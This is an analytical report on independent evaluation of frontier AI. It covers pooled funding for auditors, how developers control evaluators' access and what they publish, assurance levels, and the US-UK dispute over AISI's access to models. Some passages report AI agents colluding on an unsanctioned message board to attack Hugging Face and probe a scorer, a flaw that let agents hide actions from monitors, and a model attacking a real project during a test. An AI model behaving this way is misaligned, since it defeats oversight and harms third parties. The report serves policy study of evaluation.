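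An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, gives stronger evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) covers 473 industrial plants over two years. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random, randomly assigned an auditor to each, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

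Auditors under the usual system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Their more honest reports also led the plants they audited to reduce pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not prove that switching who pays would be enough. Repeat measurements may have mattered as much as paying auditors from a central pool, because they exposed auditors who lied.

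The problem in Gujarat closely resembles the one in developer-paid AI evaluation, but the remedy would be harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluators often have no agreed limit, and two competent teams can get different results by using different prompts or tools. A second team would also need access to the same version of the model. Gujarat's plants already had to undergo audits, whereas most evaluations of frontier models are voluntary, so a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse to take part.

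AI evaluators may also be less likely to lie outright than Gujarat's auditors were, because only a few organisations test frontier models, journalists and researchers read their reports closely, and a well-known evaluator could lose its reputation over one false statement. This scrutiny gives less protection against a convenient choice of tests or a mildly worded conclusion, which are much harder for outsiders to detect. The experiment therefore supports separating evaluators from developers' money, but its 80% figure can't be used to predict how much AI evaluations would improve.

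### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory version of the central pool. It would pay independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations in the evaluation field, which could gain from compulsory demand for evaluations. The system would work as follows:

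1. **Developers pay in.** A law requires them to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected workload, including how much a developer changes its models and how complex the assessment is. Companies that use AI in their own products would contribute later, as the system grew.
2. **An oversight body approves evaluators.** It decides which IVOs qualify and for what kind of work. An IVO that can assess AI tutors in schools, for example, would not automatically be allowed to test cyber capabilities.
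3. **A separate administrator assigns the evaluator.** IVOs bid by submitting a plan, and an independent committee oversees the choice. It compares prices only among bidders that meet the requirements for expertise and security. The developer can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement.
4. **The administrator pays the evaluator.** The IVO receives money when it reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection or submitting its final assessment. Its staff must have the right certificates and follow the approved plan. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

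Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve to pay for repeating evaluations, retesting models, responding to incidents and getting a second opinion when someone contests a finding. The administrator would release the money under written rules, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block it. Without the reserve, a suspicious result might go unchecked because nobody had budgeted for a second test.

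Like the Gujarat reforms, the proposal includes central payments and repeat checks. However, a committee would choose evaluators by merit or rotation instead of at random. Random assignment is harder to manipulate, but it makes less sense when only one or two evaluators have the skills for a particular test.

American law already uses compulsory fees in other fields. Public companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid for government reviews of their products since 1992. A voluntary fund would be easier to start but less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove posts. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board relies on Meta to add more.

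### Cost, delay and capture

A pooled fund would cost developers money and burden small companies most. Kalkar and colleagues answer that those who profit from a risky product should pay to have it checked, and they propose a sliding scale to protect smaller firms. Fees are unlikely to trouble the largest developers, given what Anthropic already expects to spend on evaluation capacity. A bigger difficulty is that the plan needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, certifiers and a way to settle disputes, most of which do not yet exist. A government could start with only the largest developers and the most dangerous capabilities, though even that would need a law.

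Delay is a more serious objection. If leading developers release models about every two months, bidding and appeals could take longer than the gap between releases. Collecting fees in advance and approving IVOs before they are needed would save some time. The administrator could save more by assigning an evaluator to a developer for a year or two instead of holding a contest for every model. The evaluator would then get to know the developer's systems, but its staff would also have longer to form the friendships that worry METR's critics. Rotating evaluators at the end of each term would limit that risk.

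Developers could also try to capture the administrator, because influence over one office would give them influence over every evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping developers and IVOs out of its governance. Committee members would serve fixed terms and disclose their conflicts, a public body would approve the fund's budget, and independent auditors would publish a yearly review of its accounts. The administrator would not need to see the findings, which would make favourable ones harder to reward.

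These safeguards do not solve the shortage of people who understand frontier models. Many of the experts who could judge competing bids have worked for developers, hope to do so or have friends there. If the government controlled the fund, a ministry that wanted a national company to succeed could also appoint a sympathetic administrator. A pooled fund would still make favouritism easier to spot than private contracts do, if the administrator published every bid, assignment and payment.

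## How do developers control what evaluators see and publish?

Developers usually set the terms on which outsiders test an unreleased model. They decide whom to invite, which version to provide, how long testing lasts, which safeguards to switch off, which internal documents to share, and whether to review the report before publication. They settle most of these terms in individually negotiated contracts, which Brundage and colleagues note the public rarely sees. In 2026, however, METR, Transluce and Apollo Research disclosed some of the conditions they had accepted.

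### From invitation to publication

An evaluator in Britain or the United States cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, and the developer may also want a say in who does the work. The nonprofit research lab Transluce describes one such arrangement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its team will work inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026, but OpenAI must first approve each member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for people who will handle company secrets, but a developer could also use them to keep out a known critic.

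In May 2026 CAISI signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks. No federal law requires the companies to submit a particular model or to wait for CAISI's results before releasing it, so CAISI's main leverage is that a company may not want to offend the government.

A developer has many versions of a model or system, including snapshots from different stages of training, models for internal use, and variants for individual customers, but an invitation to evaluators covers only particular ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit could correctly find the main product well controlled and miss a riskier version elsewhere. Systems can also change during the audit. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They assessed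 the system as it was up to 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published in October.

Access before a release tends to be short. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator. One chose more than three weeks and another more than two, from options that went up to more than five. AISI's lightest tests can take two weeks, so a two-week window leaves little time to follow up on a worrying result.

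The developer also decides whether to grant AISI's request to switch off a model's safeguards, and how closely evaluators can study the systems around the model. In the summer pilot, OpenAI let METR and Redwood read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An outsider who could only send prompts to the finished product would probably have missed it.

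Internal documents matter most when an evaluator reviews a developer's argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the full report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and other materials, so METR could comment on the passages Anthropic had cut from the public version. But an evaluator can't confirm that a developer is telling the truth from documents the developer wrote. METR said of its first such review, in 2025, that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

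Finally, the developer may see the evaluator's text before the public does and change its own report in response. METR was open about this with Anthropic. It reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 report, published both reviews, and told readers to rely on its review of the version it first received (METR, 2026). METR did the same in May with its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, and included an appendix on how its two reviews differed (METR, 2026). The pilot at OpenAI was much less open. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

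### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels measure the strength of the evidence, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, the option to switch some safeguards off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides |
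| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, the ability to remove all safeguards, safety documents, and interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs, and problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring tools, and collusion between several parties |
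| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence, repeats a sample of the company's own tests, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. These checks can expose careless work or selective reporting of favorable results, but probably not a well-planned fraud. AAL-3 is designed to catch most deliberate concealment, and it requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and could one day help the United States and China check that each is keeping to an AI safety agreement.

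The proposal's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. In January 2026 its authors called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Some of them work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits, but the levels are still a useful way to compare evaluations.

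In a typical evaluation today, an outside team queries an unreleased model for two or three weeks. This reaches AAL-1 at best, or not even that if the team gets no internal information. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are harder to classify. METR saw unredacted documents, which is characteristic of AAL-2, but it accepted too much without checking it to fully meet that standard. Embedded evaluators are more likely to reach AAL-2, but only if they stay for months and can look beyond a fixed list of questions.

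### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes their experience. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. Their evidence included transcripts of the agents' work. They told OpenAI about gaps in the data but received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit.

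METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

The transcripts are good evidence that the agents coordinated but weaker evidence of why, because a model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour. The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the records. They could ask about gaps they noticed, but they could have overlooked a missing record that left no obvious gap. They had the least time to study the most complete set of transcripts.

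OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Developers can therefore influence a report through their control over future invitations, even without dictating its wording.

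### The promise of employee-like access

The attack increased pressure on developers to let outsiders see more. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon pledged the same and spoke of "employee-like access", according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

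Anthropic named Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded evaluator that month, before the two had agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic added METR in October. Kalkar and colleagues criticise Anthropic's more general promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" as vague, because it doesn't specify who decides what is enough.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators. The details below come from the evaluators' announcements and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

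| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms or focus |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine attempts to align or control them | Six staff for four months |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find faults and check alignment | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two separate assessments | Focuses on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards |
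| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, without payment |

Transluce and Apollo will have access that outsiders rarely get. Transluce will be able to read models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. Apollo will get relevant code and data, as well as results from training runs, and will be able to query intermediate versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The length and depth of Apollo's work bring it close to AAL-2.

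Evaluators still have less access than employees do. Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators notice what they are missing. An evaluator who can speak only to approved staff is less likely to hear about a problem that managers would prefer to keep quiet.

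OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can ask OpenAI for an official statement on things they learn informally. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

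Even approved employees may hesitate to be frank. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. That fear would make interviews less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

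### The dispute over publishing findings

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two unnamed people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

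Anthropic told Reuters that the claim did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but for new evaluators it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. This gives Anthropic time to learn whether it can trust an evaluator with its secrets, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic while the evaluator has the least freedom to publish.

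OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot did not follow that practice, though METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

Reuters saw a type of contract that developers already use with some evaluators. It can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the contract defines "confidential" broadly, an evaluator may be able to publish its conclusion but not the evidence for it. Apollo has this problem with OpenAI, which lets it publish independent conclusions but can limit how much evidence it cites.

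The November agreements let evaluators describe the limits on their work. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also say publicly if OpenAI's redactions made a meaningful difference. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A developer gives up little by granting these rights, because it can still keep information secret even if readers learn that something is missing.

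Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction is harder to justify than the others, because a developer's internal models may be its most capable and can do damage before release. The public could therefore learn least about the most important models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the organisation.

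### Why developers want limits

Developers have good reasons to worry about security. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, and they think there are probably other cases that aren't public. Anyone who stole a model could run it without the developer's safeguards. Privacy law can also restrict access to datasets, and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain technical details.

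Reuters' sources said the companies also feared that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The same evaluator may work with direct competitors, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI. One possible measure would bar a person embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another would have company employees watch the evaluators work, which might protect secrets but could also discourage other employees from speaking openly.

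When an evaluator finds a way past a safeguard, the developer can reasonably ask it to leave the method out of its report or delay publication until the flaw is fixed. The developer has much less reason to ask the evaluator to hide that the safeguard failed.

The hardest disputes concern information that is both valuable to competitors and necessary for judging the risk. For example, the rewards used in training may be a commercial secret, but they could also show that the developer was accidentally teaching its model to deceive. If the developer alone decides whether to share such information, it can withhold it to protect its reputation and cite commercial secrecy as the reason. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data is unfavourable, but Apollo may struggle to check this because OpenAI can still refuse on grounds of security, intellectual property or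 technical difficulty.

### Secure access, tiered reports and an arbitrator

Other industries let outsiders inspect confidential information without taking it away. In company mergers, a "clean team" can study a competitor's confidential information but takes no part in business decisions that could use it. METR and Redwood worked under similar limits at OpenAI, where they were escorted and used company devices that never left the building. Brundage and colleagues add that a secure environment should stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. Otherwise, the developer could learn the questions and train its next model to pass them.

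Software could eventually protect both the evaluator's and the developer's secrets. Anthropic and AISI have tried PySyft, a system from the organisation OpenMined that uses protected areas of a computer chip to run an evaluation while hiding the tests from the developer and the model from the evaluator. They have used it only on small systems that are not in commercial use, so it cannot yet replace sending evaluators on site.

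Tiered reports, as proposed by Kalkar and colleagues, would address the conflict over publication. The developer and an oversight body would receive the full findings, as would a regulator or court if the developer needed to take corrective action. The public would receive a statement of the overall result, what the evaluator had examined and the limits of the work. Transluce's arrangement already has two tiers, but the full report goes to a committee within OpenAI's structure rather than to an outside body.

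Kalkar and colleagues would also let an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access. The evaluator would record what it needed and why, and a developer that objected would have to propose an alternative. If the two could not agree, the arbitrator would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly lets online platforms propose other data when researchers request access. For AI evaluations, the main difficulty is speed. A decision made after the model's release is of little use for pre-deployment testing, so an arbitrator would need experts on call and deadlines measured in days.

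A developer might also gain from refusing access if the report did not mention the missing evidence. To prevent this, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, which Kalkar and colleagues want regulators to treat as a valid finding. Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that if a developer refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do. This would deter refusals more strongly, but it would need a fair way to decide which ones were justified.

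### Legal protection for researchers

Adan and colleagues note that researchers who test a model without an invitation may lose access to it or face legal threats, and that this has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise or law that protects research done in good faith. A developer could offer one by promising not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they follow agreed rules. A law would be more dependable, because a company could not withdraw it after an embarrassing finding.

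Legal protection for evaluators needs limits, or people planning attacks could claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues would reserve it for auditors who follow established best practices, and want victims to still have someone to hold liable. A draft federal bill published in June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Such broad immunity could encourage evaluators to publish unwelcome findings, but it could also protect a careless evaluator that wrongly declared a dangerous system safe.

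Even if evaluators were immune from lawsuits, a developer could still choose a friendlier evaluator next time. More than 200 researchers have signed the September letter on minimum conditions for independence, which calls for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings. Employees who talk to evaluators also need protection, because they risk more than losing a contract. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for employees to report that their company has withheld or manipulated evidence, and rewards for those who do.

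## Can one government stop another from testing a model?

One government can stop another from testing a model, at least when the developer is based in the first government's country and the model is unreleased or restricted. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until American officials had reviewed them. AISI already lacked access to Mythos 5.1, a version of Anthropic's newest model with relaxed safeguards. Britain had no legal power to demand access, so ministers had to negotiate with the companies and with Washington.

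### How the dispute unfolded

Anthropic released its new model in two versions on 1 September. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards that block much work on cyberattacks and biology. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only "a set of US organizations" could use Mythos 5.1 at first, and the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

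About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. No developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to the FT report as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

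AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. Mint reported that he also cited the GPT-6 Astra test as evidence that AISI still saw some of the world's most capable models before release.

On 24 September Politico reported the White House's request and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard republished. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Anthropic would not discuss the request with Politico, OpenAI would not discuss it with Bloomberg, and the White House did not respond to either outlet.

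The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers to "retain" early access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan's lobbying.

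### Which models did AISI receive?

AISI doesn't publish a list of the models it receives. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in January, Narayan (2026) declined to give a "running commentary" on AISI's tests. Outsiders have to piece the list together from AISI's publications and officials' remarks.

In April AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI had a later model, Mythos 5, by July, when that model tried to attack a real software project during an AISI evaluation.

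| Model | Did AISI have access? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Yes, in April 2026 | AISI's published results |
| Mythos 5 | Yes, by July | AISI's report on its own incident |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not at release on 1 September; unknown since | Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, before its release in September | De Zoete's letter and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unknown | Press reports only |
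| Gemini 4 Argon | Yes, by 12 October | Narayan's speech |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, by 1 December | AISI's Zero Energy results |

The three models in the "unknown" row came out on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked them to the White House request, but neither company confirmed that it had withheld them.

Narayan's speech is weak evidence that the reported restriction had ended. The one model he named came from Google, and the reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. AISI's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that it had access to a newer OpenAI model by December, but doesn't show when it first received that access.

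It is not publicly known whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. AISI's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), analysed an incident involving the older Mythos 5. Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident on the same day, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari), so the two organisations were still cooperating after the dispute.

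Reports of the request rely on unnamed officials, but it probably happened, since sources in both governments described it. It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's statement that it was coordinating wider access with the US government suggests that Washington had a say, but the company gave no public reason for withholding the model at the time. It is also unclear how long any wider interruption lasted. Seventeen days passed between Bloomberg's confirmation and Narayan's speech, but The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

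AISI could still test the publicly available Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. But AISI could test Fable only after its release, and would have had to bypass its safeguards to measure the model's underlying abilities. Anthropic described the model's cybersecurity abilities as the strongest of any model it had released, so AISI lost access in the field where its work is best known. The independent evaluator METR did test the model's ability to automate AI research.

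### Why the United States wanted to test first

The unnamed American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. A model that can find unknown software flaws gives whoever gets it first a head start in repairing or exploiting them. Each additional organisation with access also increases the risk of a leak.

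The official said US review was the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that policy only if American officials had already finished reviewing the model or had made an exception. Requiring US review first would not necessarily exclude AISI, but it could shorten the few weeks outside testers usually get before a release.

The security argument is weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for a model that only its developer can use, because Anthropic was already selling the same model, with stronger safeguards, around the world. Keeping the less restricted version from criminals makes sense, but AISI belongs to an allied government and had already handled the model's predecessors. Washington could have objected that AISI's test of Mythos 5 had led to an attempted attack on a real project, though the official did not mention this in the reported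 explanation. That objection would not favour American testers, because American companies had caused similar incidents in their own tests.

British officials replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". A flaw in widely used software endangers both countries, and when AISI finds a fault in a model, the developer can fix it for every user. Narayan had told Parliament in March that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. He gave no figures, but he was describing a benefit that American companies would lose if AISI were shut out. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. An American review without AISI might miss faults that a joint one would catch.

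Outsiders also struggle to judge how thorough the American review is. The Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, despite a request from groups on the left and right, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Politics may have mattered too. In the week of Politico's report, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, promoted AISI at the United Nations as a leader in AI safety and called for "a single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". A British institute that tests American models and helps to write international standards could look like a future foreign regulator to an administration with that view.

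### How Britain depends on American companies and their government

AISI needs a developer that is willing to share its model and an American government that allows it to.

The American government can also turn a request into an order. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that in June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Anthropic suspended access for every customer to comply. The department lifted the ban less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). After that, Anthropic had good reason to take even an informal request seriously, because refusing might bring another ban, while refusing AISI carries no legal penalty.

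Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is American. Having data centres in Britain also gives the government little extra control. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* reports an estimate that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign companies own or control much of the remaining capacity in Britain, and they or their governments could restrict its use.

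AISI can study models that anyone can download, since no government can recall every copy. It can also examine commercial models once they are on sale in Britain. It therefore depends most on others when testing is most useful, before a release and with the safeguards off. Narayan acknowledged the problem in October, saying that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

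### What could Britain use as leverage?

AISI's technical skill has been Britain's most effective source of leverage so far. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and security experts widely cited the findings. Developers get skilled testing without building every test themselves. A minister told Parliament in June that AISI had early access because developers respected it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

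AISI's skill matters less when a developer wants to cooperate but its government objects. That skill could also fade if AISI lost access for long, because evaluators learn how to test the newest models by working with them. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than the next two years "unserious". That is too pessimistic if OpenAI and Google continue to share their models, but he is right that AISI can't count on keeping its access.

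Britain could also refuse to let a developer sell a model such as Fable 5.1 there until AISI had tested the version with relaxed safeguards. The developer would have to weigh British sales against the trouble of sharing the model, and British users would go without it if the developer stayed away. If Washington had forbidden the developer to share the model, it would have to obey its own government and might have to leave the British market. The EU has a much larger market and some legal powers over developers, yet its cybersecurity agency needed months of talks to get access to Mythos 5. When the agency began testing that model in September, it still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

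A longer-term plan is for Britain to make something that American companies need. The minister who spoke in June wanted Britain to bring "technologies that no one else can do without", and saw AI hardware as one of its most promising fields. Building a British rival to the leading models would be much harder. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey consider direct competition with the United States and China all but impossible because those countries have invested so much. Even in hardware, British start-ups would first have to become suppliers that American developers could not easily replace.

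Agreements with other governments could bring results sooner. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly, but that did not prevent the 2026 dispute. A more detailed agreement could set a deadline for the American review, after which AISI would receive the same version of the model. It could also require the two institutes to share their results and set security rules for AISI's staff and computers. This would address the American official's concern, and Washington would give up little if it only wants to test first. A later administration could still abandon the agreement, but it would have to break a written commitment rather than quietly call a company.

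Other countries have the same problem. After the June restrictions, delegates from national AI safety institutes met in Seoul and called for Washington to inform them earlier if it plans similar steps (Yoo, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, 2026). Britain has said it will work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The AI Security Institute has also announced agreements with Australia and Germany. Together these countries could divide up the testing and offer developers one set of requirements. But they all rely on American models, so they would still need American consent, and Trump's hostility to global regulation makes a broad treaty with the United States unlikely.

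Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute relying on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Asked about compulsory testing in October 2025, Narayan described AISI's work as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers. A legal duty to allow testing would help if a company that does business in Britain preferred not to share a model. It could not override an American export ban, and a company facing both laws would probably obey its home government. Britain could then fine the company or block its products, but AISI would still not have the model.

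## What has the UK government done with AISI's findings?

The British government has used AISI's findings to warn businesses, justify new spending and argue for an international agreement. As of early December 2026, however, it had not passed a law requiring frontier developers to act on the findings. If AISI finds that a model is dangerous, ministers can ask the developer to fix or withhold it, but they have no power designed to block its release.

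### AISI's place in government

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and disbanded the science department. Much of the department's AI work went to an enlarged business department, but AISI went to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Koopman reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026).

The reorganisation split responsibility for AI among several ministers. Koopman lists an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which directs overall strategy, and a business department that handles AI growth and investment. Cyber security policy went to the culture department. Narayan, the AI minister, works for both the prime minister's office and the business department. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), a journalist warned that it was unclear how much of this Narayan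 would oversee day to day. If AISI found that a model was good at hacking, at least three departments would have an interest in the response, and one of them would be seeking investment from AI companies.

AISI's closest partner on hacking is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI measures what models can do, while the NCSC tracks real attacks and advises organisations on how to defend themselves.

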